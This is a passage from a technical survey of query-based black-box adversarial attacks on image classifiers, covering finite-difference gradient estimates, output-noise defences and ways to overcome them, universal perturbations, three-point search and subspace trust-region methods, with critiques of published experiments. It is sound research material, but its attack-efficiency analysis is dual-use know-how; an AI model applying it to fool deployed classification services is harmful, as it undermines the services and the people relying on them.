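The first term comes from curvature. Over a distance $h$ the loss departs from its tangent line by at most $Mh^2/2$, and the attacker divides by $h$. The second term covers the case in which the two measurement errors have opposite signs and add up to $2s$. Setting the derivative with respect to $h$, $M/2-2s/h^2$, to zero gives the best distance and the smallest bound:

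$$h=2\sqrt{s/M},\qquad \text{error}\le 2\sqrt{sM}.$$

If $M=1$ and the loss is rounded to three decimal places, then $s=0.0005$, and the best $h$ and the error bound are both about 0.045. A gradient of length 1 in 3,072 dimensions has a typical slope of $1/\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.018$ along a random direction. Even at the best $h$, the error can be two and a half times as large as the slope the attacker wants to measure.

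This is a worst case, because the curvature along a random direction is often well below its maximum and rounding errors along different directions partly cancel. However, the typical slope shrinks as images get larger, to about 0.0026 for a 224 by 224 colour image, while the error bound stays the same.

Taking logarithms can magnify rounding error. If a service rounds its probabilities to three decimals, the error in the logarithm of a probability is up to about 0.0005 divided by that probability, or 0.05 for a target class with probability 0.01. The service would return zero for any probability below 0.0005, and zero has no logarithm, so a targeted attack may have no usable values to compare if its target class starts out very improbable.

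The central estimator tolerates larger distances because curvature that is the same on both sides adds equally to both loss values and cancels when the attacker subtracts one from the other. If the third derivative along $u$ is at most $T$, the error is at most $Th^2/6+s/h$. With $T=1$ and the same rounding, the best $h$ is about 0.11 and the bound falls to 0.0066, roughly a third of the typical slope on a CIFAR-10 image. However, both bounds assume a smooth loss, and many networks violate this assumption because they are built from piecewise-linear units, which have kinks.

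### Defences that randomise the output

A defender can exploit this sensitivity by adding noise to the scores. Park, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Output Randomization*, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each class probability before returning it. The noise has to be small enough to leave most labels unchanged but large enough to make the finite differences unreliable.

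If the correct class leads another class by a gap $\delta$, the noise reverses their order with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. (Park and colleagues divide by the variance $2\sigma^2$ instead of the standard deviation, which understates the risk for small $\sigma$.) With a gap of 0.5 and $\sigma=0.01$, a reversal would need a deviation of 35 standard deviations, so ordinary users would see no wrong labels from the noise.

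Noise is a much bigger problem for an attacker who relies on tiny differences. If each measured loss has an error with standard deviation 0.01, a central difference with $h=0.0001$ divides the difference of two such errors by 0.0002, so the estimated slope has a standard deviation of about 71.

Park and colleagues tested three attacks on 100 correctly classified ImageNet images. Without the defence, the attack of Ilyas and colleagues succeeded on every image. Its success rate fell to 73% with a noise variance of 0.0001 and to 2% with a variance of 0.01. The success rate of a later "bandit" attack, which carries information about the gradient from one step to the next, fell from 92% to 58% and 7% at the same variances. ZOO's success rate fell from 69% to zero at the highest variance tested, 0.0576. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a variance below one millionth was enough to block ZOO. ZOO is probably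 so sensitive to the noise because it shifts a single pixel value by 0.0001, whereas a Gaussian direction shifts every pixel and moves the image much farther for the same $h$.

An attacker can reduce the effect of the noise by repeating each query and averaging the outputs, or by increasing $h$. Averaging $k$ outputs divides the standard deviation of the noise by $\sqrt k$. In the example above, reducing the slope's standard deviation from 71 to 1 would take 5,000 repetitions of every query. Increasing $h$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 reduces it to 0.71 with no extra queries, but can increase the error from curvature.

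Park and colleagues tested both averaging and a larger $h$. With averaging and twice the usual query limit, ZOO still failed in its standard form, but it succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with an update that also uses estimated curvature. That test used $\sigma=1$, the lowest noise level at which the same attack failed without averaging. Noise this strong would make the service unusable, since it would rank a given class with probability 0 above a class with probability 1 about 24% of the time. Increasing $h$ helped only slightly against the defended MNIST network, and it sharply reduced ZOO's success against the undefended one.

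They also argue that averaging cannot remove the error completely, because the average of a logarithm differs from the logarithm of an average. This applies to an attacker who averages losses, but one who averages the returned probabilities before taking the logarithm can avoid the bias if the noise is independent between queries.

Output randomisation is a form of gradient masking, since it leaves the adversarial examples in place. In the same study, a white-box attacker overcame the noise by averaging over a few samples.

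### Orthogonal and independent directions

Independent random directions overlap, so some queries measure partly the same slope. An attacker can avoid this by making the directions orthogonal, that is, at right angles to one another. The benefit is easy to calculate when the loss is linear near the current image and the scores are exact. With orthogonal unit directions, the estimate is $n/p$ times the projection of the gradient onto the space they span. Dividing the mean squared error by the squared length of the gradient gives

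$$\frac{n-p}{p}\ \text{ for orthogonal directions},\qquad \frac{n-1}{p}\ \text{ for independent directions}.$$

Orthogonal and independent random unit directions give the same mean squared error when there is only one direction, and similar errors while the number of directions $p$ is a small fraction of the input dimension $n$. For 50 directions on a CIFAR-10 image, orthogonality lowers the mean squared error by only 1.6%.

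Rando, Molinari and colleagues (2025), in *A Structured Tour of Optimization with Finite Differences*, prove that the forward estimator's mean squared error is never larger with orthogonal directions drawn uniformly at random than with independent ones, for any loss to which the estimator applies. They also compare five ways of generating structured directions with three kinds of independent directions: Gaussian, uniform on the unit sphere, and vectors with random entries of 1 and −1.

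The methods for generating structured directions differ mainly in how much computation they need:

| Method | Construction | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|
| QR | Make the columns of a random Gaussian matrix orthogonal | of order $np^2$ |
| Coordinates | Pick $p$ pixels at random | negligible |
| Householder | Reflect the first $p$ coordinate directions in a random plane | of order $np$ |
| Permuted Householder | Reflect $p$ randomly chosen coordinate directions | of order $np$ |
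| Butterfly | Combine many small random rotations | of order $n\log n$ |

Rando and colleagues timed each method 500 times at several sizes. All the structured methods except QR took about as long as drawing independent directions. For an MNIST image with 261 directions, $np^2$ is about 53 million and $np$ about 205,000. The timings assume enough memory to hold all the directions at once.

The plain Householder method performed poorly when $p$ was below $n$, probably because it tests nearly the same $p$ pixels at every step. Reflecting a coordinate direction in a random plane hardly changes it when $n$ is large. Choosing new coordinates at each step fixed the problem without adding computation. The basic construction of butterfly directions requires $n$ to be a power of two. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the extended version builds rotations for 512 dimensions and uses single-pixel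 directions for the remaining 272.

Their tests on synthetic functions with 500 variables match the pattern of the linear calculation. Structured directions gave consistently better gradient estimates once $p$ reached about a third of $n$, and much better ones at $p=n$. Within 10,000 evaluations, they also reached lower function values, and the difference was clear when $p$ was above $n/2$. On some functions $p=n$ did slightly worse than $p=n/2$, because each estimate used more evaluations and left fewer steps. On a set of standard test problems with 6 to 1,000 variables, all the methods except plain Householder eventually solved about the same share of problems, but most structured methods did so sooner when $p\ge n/2$. With only two directions, coordinates and butterflies did worse than the others. A coordinate direction doesn't help when the function barely depends on that variable.

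### The attack on 100 MNIST images

The same study includes an attack on 100 randomly chosen MNIST test images, with 30,000 evaluations for each. The network classifies 98.5% of test images correctly. Rando and colleagues trained it with defensive distillation, an early defence in which a second network learns from the softened probabilities of a first. For an original image $z$ of class $y$ and an altered image $x'$, the loss is

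$$\max\Big\{\log f_y(x')-\max_{j\ne y}\log f_j(x'),\,-1\Big\}+25\,\|x'-z\|_2^2 ,$$

where $f_j$ is now the probability of class $j$. The first part is the untargeted margin, cut off at −1, and the second penalises large perturbations. There is no fixed bound. Every method uses forward differences with $h=10^{-7}$ and chooses its step size by a line search, which tries a step, accepts it if the loss falls enough and otherwise tries a shorter one.

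Using more directions makes each gradient estimate more accurate but allows fewer steps. The root-mean-square errors below come from the linear calculation for $n=784$ and are given as multiples of the gradient's length. The last column assumes that the attacker stores the current loss and that the line search accepts its first trial.

| Directions | Error, orthogonal | Error, independent | Most steps in 30,000 queries |
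|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 10,000 |
| 261 ($n/3$) | 1.42 | 1.73 | 114 |
| 392 ($n/2$) | 1.00 | 1.41 | 76 |
| 784 ($n$) | 0 | 1.00 | 38 |

An estimate with an error above 1 can still be useful. On a linear loss it never points uphill, and the line search can correct its length.

With at least $n/3$ directions, structured methods consistently solved a larger share of the 100 problems than independent ones. No method solved any of the problems with two directions. Rando and colleagues plot these shares but do not give the numbers, so the size of the advantage is hard to state precisely.

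"Solved" means passing Moré and Wild's accuracy test with $\tau=0.5$, which requires half of the best known decrease in loss. All the runs start from a very large perturbation, so the penalty contributes heavily to the initial loss. Turning one black pixel white adds 25, whereas the margin cannot contribute less than −1. A run could therefore achieve much of the required decrease by shrinking the perturbation, without fooling the network. It could also fool the network and still miss the threshold, and Rando and colleagues point out that the failures with two directions do not rule out adversarial examples.

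The starting point may also have caused a numerical problem. To keep pixels in range, the experiment writes each one as a hyperbolic tangent of the search variable, and this function is almost flat at the ends of its range. At the starting value, shifting the variable for a mid-grey pixel by $10^{-7}$ changes the pixel by about $4\times10^{-16}$, close to the limit of double-precision arithmetic. In ZOO's original tests on MNIST, where most pixels are near black or white, gradient estimates vanished with the same transformation, so those tests clipped the pixels instead.

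The choice of $h$ also limits what the experiment can show about remote services. A distance of $10^{-7}$ works when the tester runs the network locally at high precision. But if the loss were rounded to three decimals, the measurement term $2s/h$ in the error bound would be 10,000.

The clearest practical limit is the number of directions. A third of the dimension is 261 for MNIST, but 1,024 for CIFAR-10 and 50,176 for a 224 by 224 colour image. With a budget of 10,000 queries, an attacker using that many directions could take nine steps on CIFAR-10 and could not finish a single estimate on ImageNet. The experiment supports using orthogonal directions for small images with large query budgets. It gives little reason to expect an advantage for attacks that use a few dozen directions per step, although trying the less computationally demanding constructions would add almost no computation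 to these attacks.

### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single change $d$ that an attacker adds to many images, hoping that the network will misclassify most of them. The loss is then an average over $N$ images, so one forward-difference gradient estimate with all $n$ coordinates takes $N(n+1)$ queries, compared with $n+1$ for a single image.

Rando, Traoré and colleagues (2025), in *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences*, try to save queries with a method called VR-SZD. It first makes an accurate estimate $\bar g$ at a reference perturbation $\bar d$, using all the images and all the coordinates. It then takes $m$ cheaper steps, each using only $b$ randomly chosen images and $p$ orthogonal directions per image. If $\hat g_B$ is the cheap estimate, each step follows

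$$v=\hat g_B(d_k)-\hat g_B(\bar d)+\bar g .$$

Both quick estimates use the same images and directions. While $d_k$ stays close to $\bar d$, their errors are similar and largely cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The accurate estimate supplies the rest of the gradient estimate. After $m$ steps, the method makes a new accurate estimate and repeats the process.

In this experiment, the methods search for one perturbation for each of three MNIST digits, 1, 4 and 9. The network is again distilled and has a test accuracy of 98.66%. Each method gets 10 million function evaluations and ten runs. The loss averages the cut-off log-probability margin over the images of the digit and adds $0.5\|d\|_2^2$. For all three digits, VR-SZD lowered both the loss and the classification accuracy faster than methods that used independent directions or all the coordinates. Rando and colleagues attribute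 this to better estimates from fewer queries, which permit larger steps.

The fall in accuracy is more informative than the fall in loss. Each run starts by subtracting between 0.3 and 0.5 from every pixel, on a scale where black and white differ by 1. This makes the penalty about 64 on average, so the loss can fall a long way just because the perturbation shrinks. The accuracy curves measure misclassification directly, but the attack sets no fixed limit on the perturbation's size, so two methods may have reached the same accuracy with perturbations of different sizes.

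The methods also differ in more than orthogonality. VR-SZD makes its accurate estimates with forward differences, while its competitors use central differences, which need nearly twice as many function evaluations. One round of VR-SZD takes $N(n+1)+2mb(p+1)$ evaluations, compared with $2Nn+4mb$ for a competitor that uses independent directions. With $N=1{,}000$, $m=50$, $b=1$ and $p=50$, chosen here for illustration, the totals are about 790,000 and 1.57 million. The budget of 10 million evaluations would allow twelve complete rounds of VR-SZD and six of the other method, and almost all of that gap comes from using forward differences.

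VR-SZD also had an advantage in tuning. Rando and colleagues chose each method's settings by a grid search that ran every combination five times with the full budget. VR-SZD has an extra setting, the number of directions, with four candidate values, so its grid had four times as many combinations as those of the other variance-reduced methods. Its search could use at least 9.6 billion evaluations, none of which count towards the reported 10 million. Running VR-SZD with independent directions and everything else unchanged would have isolated the effect of orthogonality on the attack.

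## Stochastic three-point search and its minibatch attack experiment

Unlike a finite-difference attack, stochastic three-point search queries the images it might move to. Bergou, Gorbunov and Richtárik (2019), in *Stochastic Three Points Method for Unconstrained Smooth Minimization*, introduced the method, STP for short. One step works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction $u$, for example uniformly from all directions of length 1.
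2. Query the network at $x+\alpha u$ and $x-\alpha u$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
3. Keep whichever of $x+\alpha u$, $x-\alpha u$ and $x$ has the lowest loss.

The attacker already knows the loss at $x$ from the previous step, so each step takes two new queries, whatever the dimension. The original method has no constraints. In a bounded attack, the attacker can clip both trial images to the permitted range before querying the model.

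Two steps on a function of two variables show both possible outcomes. Take $F(x)=x_1^2+4x_2^2$ as the loss, start at $(1,\,0.5)$ and fix $\alpha=0.5$.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current point and loss | (1, 0.5): 2.00 | (0.7, 0.1): 0.53 |
| Direction $u$ | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Forward point and loss | (1.3, 0.9): 4.93 | (0.7, 0.6): 1.93 |
| Backward point and loss | (0.7, 0.1): 0.53 | (0.7, −0.4): 1.13 |
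| Result | move to the backward point | stay |

In the second step, the backward direction leads downhill, but a step of 0.5 overshoots the bottom and climbs the other side. A step of 0.1 would have reached $(0.7,\,0)$, where the loss is 0.49. Including the query at the starting point, the two steps take five queries.

### What a comparison can and cannot use

Only the order of the three losses affects the search, so replacing the loss with any strictly increasing function of it does not change the search. In a targeted attack on one image, minimising $-p_t$ and minimising $-\log p_t$ produce the same sequence of images if the random directions are the same. A finite-difference attack would take different steps for the two losses. The choice between the margin and cross-entropy losses still matters, because they can rank two images differently.

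Comparing losses also tolerates rounding better than estimating slopes does, mainly because the images are farther apart. On a CIFAR-10 image, with a gradient of length 1, a step of 0.1 along a random unit direction typically changes the loss by about 0.0018. This difference would often still be visible if the network rounded the loss to three decimals. But very short steps produce losses that the attacker cannot tell apart, and long steps overshoot.

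When the evaluations are exact, the loss can never rise, because the current image is always one of the three candidates. Bergou and colleagues note that this holds for any function and any distribution of directions, so kinks in the network do not affect it, but random noise in the scores does. If one query returns a loss far below the true value, the attacker stores that value, and later images that are actually better look worse by comparison. Querying the current image again at every step would remove the misleading value but require a third query.

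### Fixed, decreasing and adaptive steps

A single inequality explains how the step size matters. If the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance and $u$ has length 1, the best of the three points satisfies

$$F(x_{\text{new}})\;\le\; F(x)-\alpha\,|\nabla F(x)\cdot u|+\tfrac{M}{2}\alpha^2 .$$

The middle term is the decrease in loss from going downhill, and it has an absolute value because the attacker tries both signs of $u$. The last term is the most that curvature can add to the loss. At least one trial point is sure to lower the loss if $\alpha$ is below $2|\nabla F(x)\cdot u|/M$. In the second step of the example, the slope is 0.8 and $M$ is 8, so the limit is 0.2, and the step of 0.5 was too long.

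For Gaussian directions scaled to a length of about 1, the average of $|\nabla F(x)\cdot u|$ is $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ times the length of the gradient. On a CIFAR-10 image this factor is 0.0144. With a fixed step of 0.1 and $M=1$, the inequality guarantees an average decrease only while the gradient is longer than about 3.5. Below that, some directions may still help, but the attacker should expect more and more rejected steps. A shorter step extends the guarantee to smaller gradients but makes less progress per step while the gradient is large. The best fixed step for reaching a gradient of length $\epsilon$ is $\epsilon\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}/M$, so the attacker would have to know $M$ and choose $\epsilon$ in advance.

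A decreasing step, $\alpha_k=\alpha_0/\sqrt{k+1}$, removes the need to choose an accuracy. The search makes long moves first and finer ones later, but the step shrinks whether or not recent moves succeeded. A budget of 5,000 queries allows roughly 2,500 steps, which together cover a distance of at most about $99\alpha_0$. If $\alpha_0$ is too small, the search may run out of queries while still far from any adversarial example. The best $\alpha_0$ again depends on $M$ and on the lowest possible loss, neither of which the attacker knows. For both the fixed and the decreasing rule, Bergou and colleagues prove that the number of evaluations needed to find a gradient of length $\epsilon$ grows at most in proportion to $n/\epsilon^2$.

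Their adaptive rule measures the slope first:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{|F(x_k+hu)-F(x_k)|}{Mh}.$$

In the second step of the example, this rule gives $0.8/8=0.1$ for small $h$, the exact distance to the bottom along that line. The rule uses a finite difference again, so it is sensitive to rounding, and it adds a third query to each step. An inaccurate slope does less damage here than in a finite-difference attack because the attacker still compares the trial images before moving. The proofs for this rule cover only convex functions, and the loss of a neural network is generally not convex.

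Bergou and colleagues tested three-point search on 34 standard problems with 2 to 100 variables. They compared it with a one-direction finite-difference method and with a classical direct search that tries the coordinate directions, doubling its step after a success and halving it after a failure. Three-point search needed the fewest evaluations on about 40% of the problems, and each of the other two on fewer than 5%. At the strictest accuracy, however, direct search solved more problems than three-point search with a fixed step. That step was set to a tenth of the accuracy tolerance, which has no equivalent in an attack. The largest problem had about an eighth as many variables as an MNIST image has pixels.

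The early theory concerns the average over many runs, and for general smooth functions it covers only the smallest gradient found at any step. In *On the Almost Sure Convergence of the Stochastic Three Points Algorithm*, El Bakkali El Kadi and Saadi (2025) prove that, in an individual run, the gradient at the latest point tends to zero with probability one, provided that the step sizes have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum. Steps proportional to $1/k$ satisfy both conditions, but fixed steps and steps proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$ do not. The result assumes a smooth function, exact evaluations and no constraints. It also gives little indication of whether an attack will succeed, because the gradient can vanish at an image that the network still classifies correctly.

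### Comparing points on a changing batch

One step of three-point search for a universal perturbation takes $2N$ queries, because the loss is an average over $N$ images. To save queries, an attacker can draw a random batch of $b$ images at each step and compare the candidates on that batch alone. Boucherouite, Malinovsky and colleagues developed this version, called MiSTP, in *Minibatch Stochastic Three Points Method for Unconstrained Smooth Minimization* (2024).

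The stored loss is no longer usable once the batch changes. Suppose each batch contains one image, and the current perturbation has a loss of 1 on image A and 5 on image B. The last step used A, so the stored loss is 1. The new batch contains B, on which the two trial perturbations have losses of 4.5 and 5.4. Both are above 1, so the attacker would keep the current perturbation, although the first trial improves on its loss of 5 on B. The attacker could also accept a worse perturbation. If the stored loss were 5 from B, trial losses of 1.1 and 1.2 on A would look like large improvements, although the current perturbation has a loss of 1 on A.

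MiSTP avoids this by evaluating all three points on the new batch, which takes $3b$ queries. The number of queries per step therefore falls by a smaller proportion than the number of images. With 10 images and batches of 5, a step takes 15 queries instead of 20. An attacker could save a few more queries by storing each image's loss separately and reusing it when the image appears in consecutive batches.

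Even with a fair comparison on the batch, the loss over all the images can rise. A step that lowers the loss on A from 1 to 0.8 and raises it on B from 5 to 6 would pass if the batch contained only A. In the analysis of Boucherouite and colleagues, this possibility adds a term $\sigma_b$ to the bound on the expected loss, where $\sigma_b$ limits the typical gap between the batch average and the full average:

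$$\mathbb E[F(x_{k+1})]\le \mathbb E[F(x_k)]-\alpha\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi n}}\;\mathbb E\|\nabla F(x_k)\|+\tfrac{M}{2}\alpha^2+\sigma_b .$$

(The proof treats the chosen point as independent of the batch used to choose it. Allowing for the dependence would multiply $\sigma_b$ by at most $\sqrt3$.)

Shortening the step reduces the curvature term but not $\sigma_b$, so the step can now be too short as well as too long. To guarantee a gradient of length $\epsilon$, the theorem requires $\sigma_b<\epsilon^2/(\pi nM)$. For an MNIST image with $\epsilon=M=1$, this limit is about 0.0004. If the losses of individual images had a variance of 1 and the attacker sampled them with replacement, the batch would need about six million images. The required batch size grows as $n^2/\epsilon^4$ and the number of steps as $n/\epsilon^2$. Their product, of order $n^3/\epsilon^6$, matches the bound that *Stochastic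 Optimization with Random Search* (2025) attributes to MiSTP. Boucherouite and colleagues acknowledge that the theory may require large batches, but report that small ones worked in their experiments.

In *Stochastic Two Points Method for Deep Model Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Pang and Zhou (2024) leave the current point out of the comparison. Their method, S2P, always moves to the better of the two trial points, so a step takes $2b$ queries. They designed it for adapting large models without backpropagation, where each evaluation runs the model on a batch of data.

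Unlike three-point search, S2P can raise the loss even when the evaluations are exact. In the second step of the earlier example, it would move to $(0.7,\,-0.4)$ and raise the loss from 0.53 to 1.13. It can still make progress on average, because the inequality for three-point search already holds for the better of the two trial points. Pang and Zhou prove that S2P also needs on the order of $n/\epsilon^2$ evaluations. One of their adaptive step-size rules estimates the slope from a separate pair of points, which doubles the number of evaluations per step. They also show that if the attacker uses this estimate to choose both the side and the length of the step, S2P becomes an ordinary two-sided finite-difference method.

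S2P saves no queries when attacking one image with exact scores. The batch never changes, so the stored loss stays valid and three-point search already takes only two queries per step.

### The attack on ten handwritten ones

Boucherouite and colleagues tested MiSTP on a universal attack. They took 10 MNIST images of the digit 1 and searched for a single perturbation $d$ that would make the network misclassify them. The setup, including the publicly available network, comes from *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization* (2018), which gives the network's test accuracy as 99.4%. Pixels range from −0.5 to 0.5, and the altered version of image $a_i$ is

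$$a_i'=\tfrac12\tanh\!\big(\tanh^{-1}(2a_i)+d\big).$$

The hyperbolic tangent again keeps the pixels in range, but it also means that the same $d$ changes the pixels of different images by different amounts. The loss averages, over the images,

$$\|a_i'-a_i\|_2^2+c\,\max\Big\{f_{y}(a_i')-\max_{j\ne y}f_j(a_i'),\,0\Big\},\qquad c=1 ,$$

so it penalises distortion instead of imposing a fixed bound.

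The experiment compared MiSTP with three finite-difference methods. RSGF estimates the slope along one random direction on each batch. ZO-SVRG also uses one random direction, but adds the same kind of correction as VR-SZD, using a periodic estimate over all the images. ZO-SVRG-Ave is ZO-SVRG with 10 directions. All four methods used batches of five images, and the finite-difference methods used a distance of 0.01.

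The results are a plot of the loss by epoch (ten steps each) and a table of the least distortion each method achieved. MiSTP had the lowest loss, RSGF and ZO-SVRG-Ave were close to each other, and ZO-SVRG did worst. Boucherouite and colleagues do not report query counts, success rates or numerical values for the final losses. The query counts below follow from the algorithms, assuming no method reuses values from earlier steps.

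| Method | Step size | Queries per epoch | Least $\ell_2$ distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiSTP | 2 | 150 | 8.85 |
| RSGF | 30/784 ≈ 0.038 | 100 | 11.24 |
| ZO-SVRG-Ave, 10 directions | 30/784 ≈ 0.038 | 1,210 | 11.15 |
| ZO-SVRG | 5/784 ≈ 0.006 | 220 | 18.06 |

Plotting by epoch treats these methods unequally. MiSTP used about an eighth as many queries as ZO-SVRG-Ave in the same number of epochs, so its advantage over that method would be larger on a plot by queries. RSGF used a third fewer queries than MiSTP, so MiSTP's lead over it would shrink or might reverse. The comparison with RSGF matters most because RSGF can be far more query-efficient than ZO-SVRG-Ave. In *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization*, ZO-SVRG-Ave with 10 directions needed roughly 30 times as many evaluations as RSGF, there called ZO-SGD, to reach the same loss. Boucherouite and colleagues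 did plot the loss by queries in their regression experiments. The other methods needed about two to five times as many queries as MiSTP on a logistic regression problem, but RSGF performed about as well as MiSTP on ridge regression.

The tuning may also have favoured MiSTP. The MiSTP paper describes a grid search over the step sizes 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on for its experiments in general. MiSTP's step size of 2 in the attack is not on that grid, and the paper does not explain the choice. RSGF and ZO-SVRG-Ave kept the step size of the 2018 experiment.

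The RSGF formula printed for the regression experiments lacks the factor $n$ that the ZO-SVRG estimator includes. If the attack used that formula with a step size of 30/784, its moves were 784 times shorter than in the earlier setup. However, RSGF performed similarly to ZO-SVRG-Ave, which suggests that the code did include the factor.

RSGF and ZO-SVRG-Ave, the two finite-difference methods tested in both studies, did much better in the first. *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization* reports a least distortion of 5.22 for RSGF and 4.91 for ZO-SVRG-Ave with 10 directions, less than half the later figures and well below MiSTP's 8.85. The starting point could explain part of the gap. Boucherouite and colleagues state that all their runs start from a random Gaussian point, which in 784 dimensions has a length of about 28. If this includes the attack, the search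 began with a large perturbation, and the results partly reflect how fast each method shrank it.

The loss is a more serious problem. Boucherouite and colleagues describe the network's outputs $f_j$ as confidence scores between 0 and 1. For unaltered images the distortion is zero and the margin term is at most 1, so the total loss is at most 1. A successful perturbation with the reported distortion of 8.85 has a loss of at least 8.85. Leaving the images unaltered would therefore give a lower loss than any of the distortions in the table. The 2018 experiment used log-probabilities, which avoid the problem when the network is confident enough. For example, the margin between the logarithms of 0.99999 and 0.00001 is 11.5. Boucherouite and colleagues say they follow the earlier setup, so they may have used logarithms too. If they did not, a lower loss curve is not evidence of a better attack.

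The MiSTP experiment also omits three stronger finite-difference methods that were available. *Improved Zeroth-Order Variance Reduced Algorithms and Analysis for Nonconvex Optimization* (2019) reports that they beat both RSGF and ZO-SVRG-Ave in an attack on the digit 1, measured by either steps or queries.

### From ten images to one

Many of the differences between these four methods disappear in an attack on a single image. There is no batch to sample, so MiSTP becomes ordinary three-point search and needs two queries per step instead of three. The correction in ZO-SVRG also has no effect. *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization* notes that the method reduces to plain finite-difference descent when every batch contains all the images. This leaves a comparison between three-point search and finite differences with one direction or ten. MiSTP's lead on ten images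 may come from a better search or from coping better with changing batches, and the experiment cannot determine which.

This experiment also had a different goal, which was to keep reducing a penalised average for ten images of one digit. A method that shrinks a large perturbation well may not quickly find an adversarial example inside a small $\ell_\infty$ box.

The experiment gives some reason to try three-point search on images. With one random direction per step and a fixed step size, the method made progress on a problem with 784 variables, far more variables than the original tests had. On a single image, each step would take two queries, the same as a one-direction forward difference, so an attacker could compare the two methods over the same number of steps.

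## Trust-region methods in random subspaces

A trust-region method adjusts its own step length, unlike three-point search with a fixed step. It fits a simple model to a few loss values near the current image, uses the model to predict a better image and tests the prediction with a query. The method then allows longer steps if the prediction was good and shortens them if it was bad.

To keep the model small, the attacker confines each step to $p$ random directions. Put these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, in the columns of an $n\times p$ matrix $Q$. A list $s$ of $p$ numbers then describes the image $x+Qs$, and the model of its loss is

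$$m(s)=F(x)+g\cdot s+\tfrac12\,s^{\top}Hs .$$

The list $g$ holds $p$ slopes and the $p\times p$ matrix $H$ holds curvatures. A linear model leaves $H$ out. Cartis and Roberts (2024), in *Randomized Subspace Derivative-Free Optimization with Quadratic Models and Second-Order Convergence*, set out the iteration in a simple form:

1. Draw the $p$ directions at random.
2. Query some images in the subspace near $x$ and fit the model to their losses.
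3. Find the $s$ that minimises $m(s)$ among those of length at most $\Delta$, the trust-region radius. This takes no queries.
4. Query $x+Qs$ and compare the actual decrease in loss with the predicted one:

$$\rho=\frac{F(x)-F(x+Qs)}{m(0)-m(s)} .$$

5. If $\rho$ reaches a threshold such as 0.1, move to the new image and enlarge the radius. Otherwise stay and reduce the radius.

The move also requires the length of $g$ to be at least a fixed multiple of $\Delta$, because the error in the slopes grows with the radius. When the slopes are small and the radius is large, the predicted direction may be mostly error.

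### One iteration with two directions

Suppose $p=2$, the radius is 1, and the method doubles the radius after a success and halves it after a failure. The network returns these invented losses:

| Position $s$ | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.00 | 1.70 | 2.40 | 1.90 | 3.30 | 2.10 |

A linear model needs only the first three values. Its slopes are the forward differences $(1.70-2.00)/0.5=-0.6$ and $(2.40-2.00)/0.5=0.8$. The model has no minimum of its own, so the best step goes straight downhill to the edge of the region, at $(0.6,\,-0.8)$, where the predicted loss is 1.00. The attacker queries that image and gets a loss of 2.10. The ratio is $-0.1/1.0=-0.1$, so the attacker rejects the step and halves the radius.

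An attacker who keeps the model can now try again with a single query. The new step is $(0.3,\,-0.4)$ and the predicted decrease is 0.5. If the loss there is 1.80, the actual decrease is 0.2 and the ratio of actual to predicted decrease is 0.4. The attacker then accepts the step and doubles the radius back to 1.

A quadratic model uses all six values. The curvature along the first direction is $(2.00-2\times1.70+1.90)/0.5^2=2$, and the same calculation gives 2 along the second. The mixed curvature is $(2.10-1.70-2.40+2.00)/0.5^2=0$. Allowing for curvature also corrects the slopes at the current image to −1.1 and 0.3, so the model is

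$$m(s)=2-1.1\,s_1+0.3\,s_2+s_1^2+s_2^2 .$$

Its minimum is at $(0.55,\,-0.15)$, well inside the region, with a predicted loss of 1.675. If the network returns 1.68, the ratio is about 0.98.

With the starting loss already stored, the linear model took four queries to reach 1.80 and the quadratic took six to reach 1.68, but the first sample point had reached 1.70 after one query. Under the rule of Cartis and Roberts, the attacker can only move to the image that the model proposes. *CLARSTA* (Chen, Hare and Wiebe, 2025) requires the next point to be at least as good as the best permitted point queried in the iteration. This needs no extra queries and would have prevented the attacker from discarding the point with loss 1.70.

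### What a model costs

A linear model in $p$ directions has $p+1$ coefficients, and a full quadratic has $(p+1)(p+2)/2$. Fitting the model takes one loss value per coefficient. Storing the current loss saves one query and testing the proposed image adds one, so an iteration that reuses no other loss values takes as many new queries as the model has coefficients.

| Directions $p$ | Queries per iteration, linear | Iterations in 5,000 queries | Queries per iteration, quadratic | Iterations in 5,000 queries |
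|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1,666 | 6 | 833 |
| 10 | 11 | 454 | 66 | 75 |
| 20 | 21 | 238 | 231 | 21 |
| 50 | 51 | 98 | 1,326 | 3 |
| 3,072 | 3,073 | 1 | 4,723,201 | 0 |

The last row is for a CIFAR-10 image without a subspace. Even with ten directions, a full quadratic has six times as many coefficients as a linear model. Most of the quadratic's coefficients are mixed curvatures, one for each pair of directions. A quadratic without them has only $2p+1$ coefficients, or 21 for ten directions.

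Cartis and Roberts (2024) make another compromise in their practical solver, RSDFO-Q, which fits a quadratic to fewer function values than it has coefficients and uses an additional rule to fix the rest. With small subspaces, the solver handles problems of about 1,000 variables, on which comparable full-space solvers fail because the linear algebra takes too long. In *MpSub*, Wang, Yao and Xie (2026) used a subspace trust region to fine-tune language models rather than attack them. Their linear model avoids the 231 points that a full quadratic needs at $p=20$, and the method's accuracy was close to that of a tuned finite-difference method.

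A small subspace limits how much each step can lower the loss, because most of the gradient lies outside it. On average, $p$ random directions capture a share $p/n$ of the gradient's squared length. For a CIFAR-10 image, ten directions typically capture about 5.7% of the gradient's length and fifty capture about 13%. With ten directions and a gradient of length 1, the best step within a radius of 0.1 would lower the loss by only about 0.006.

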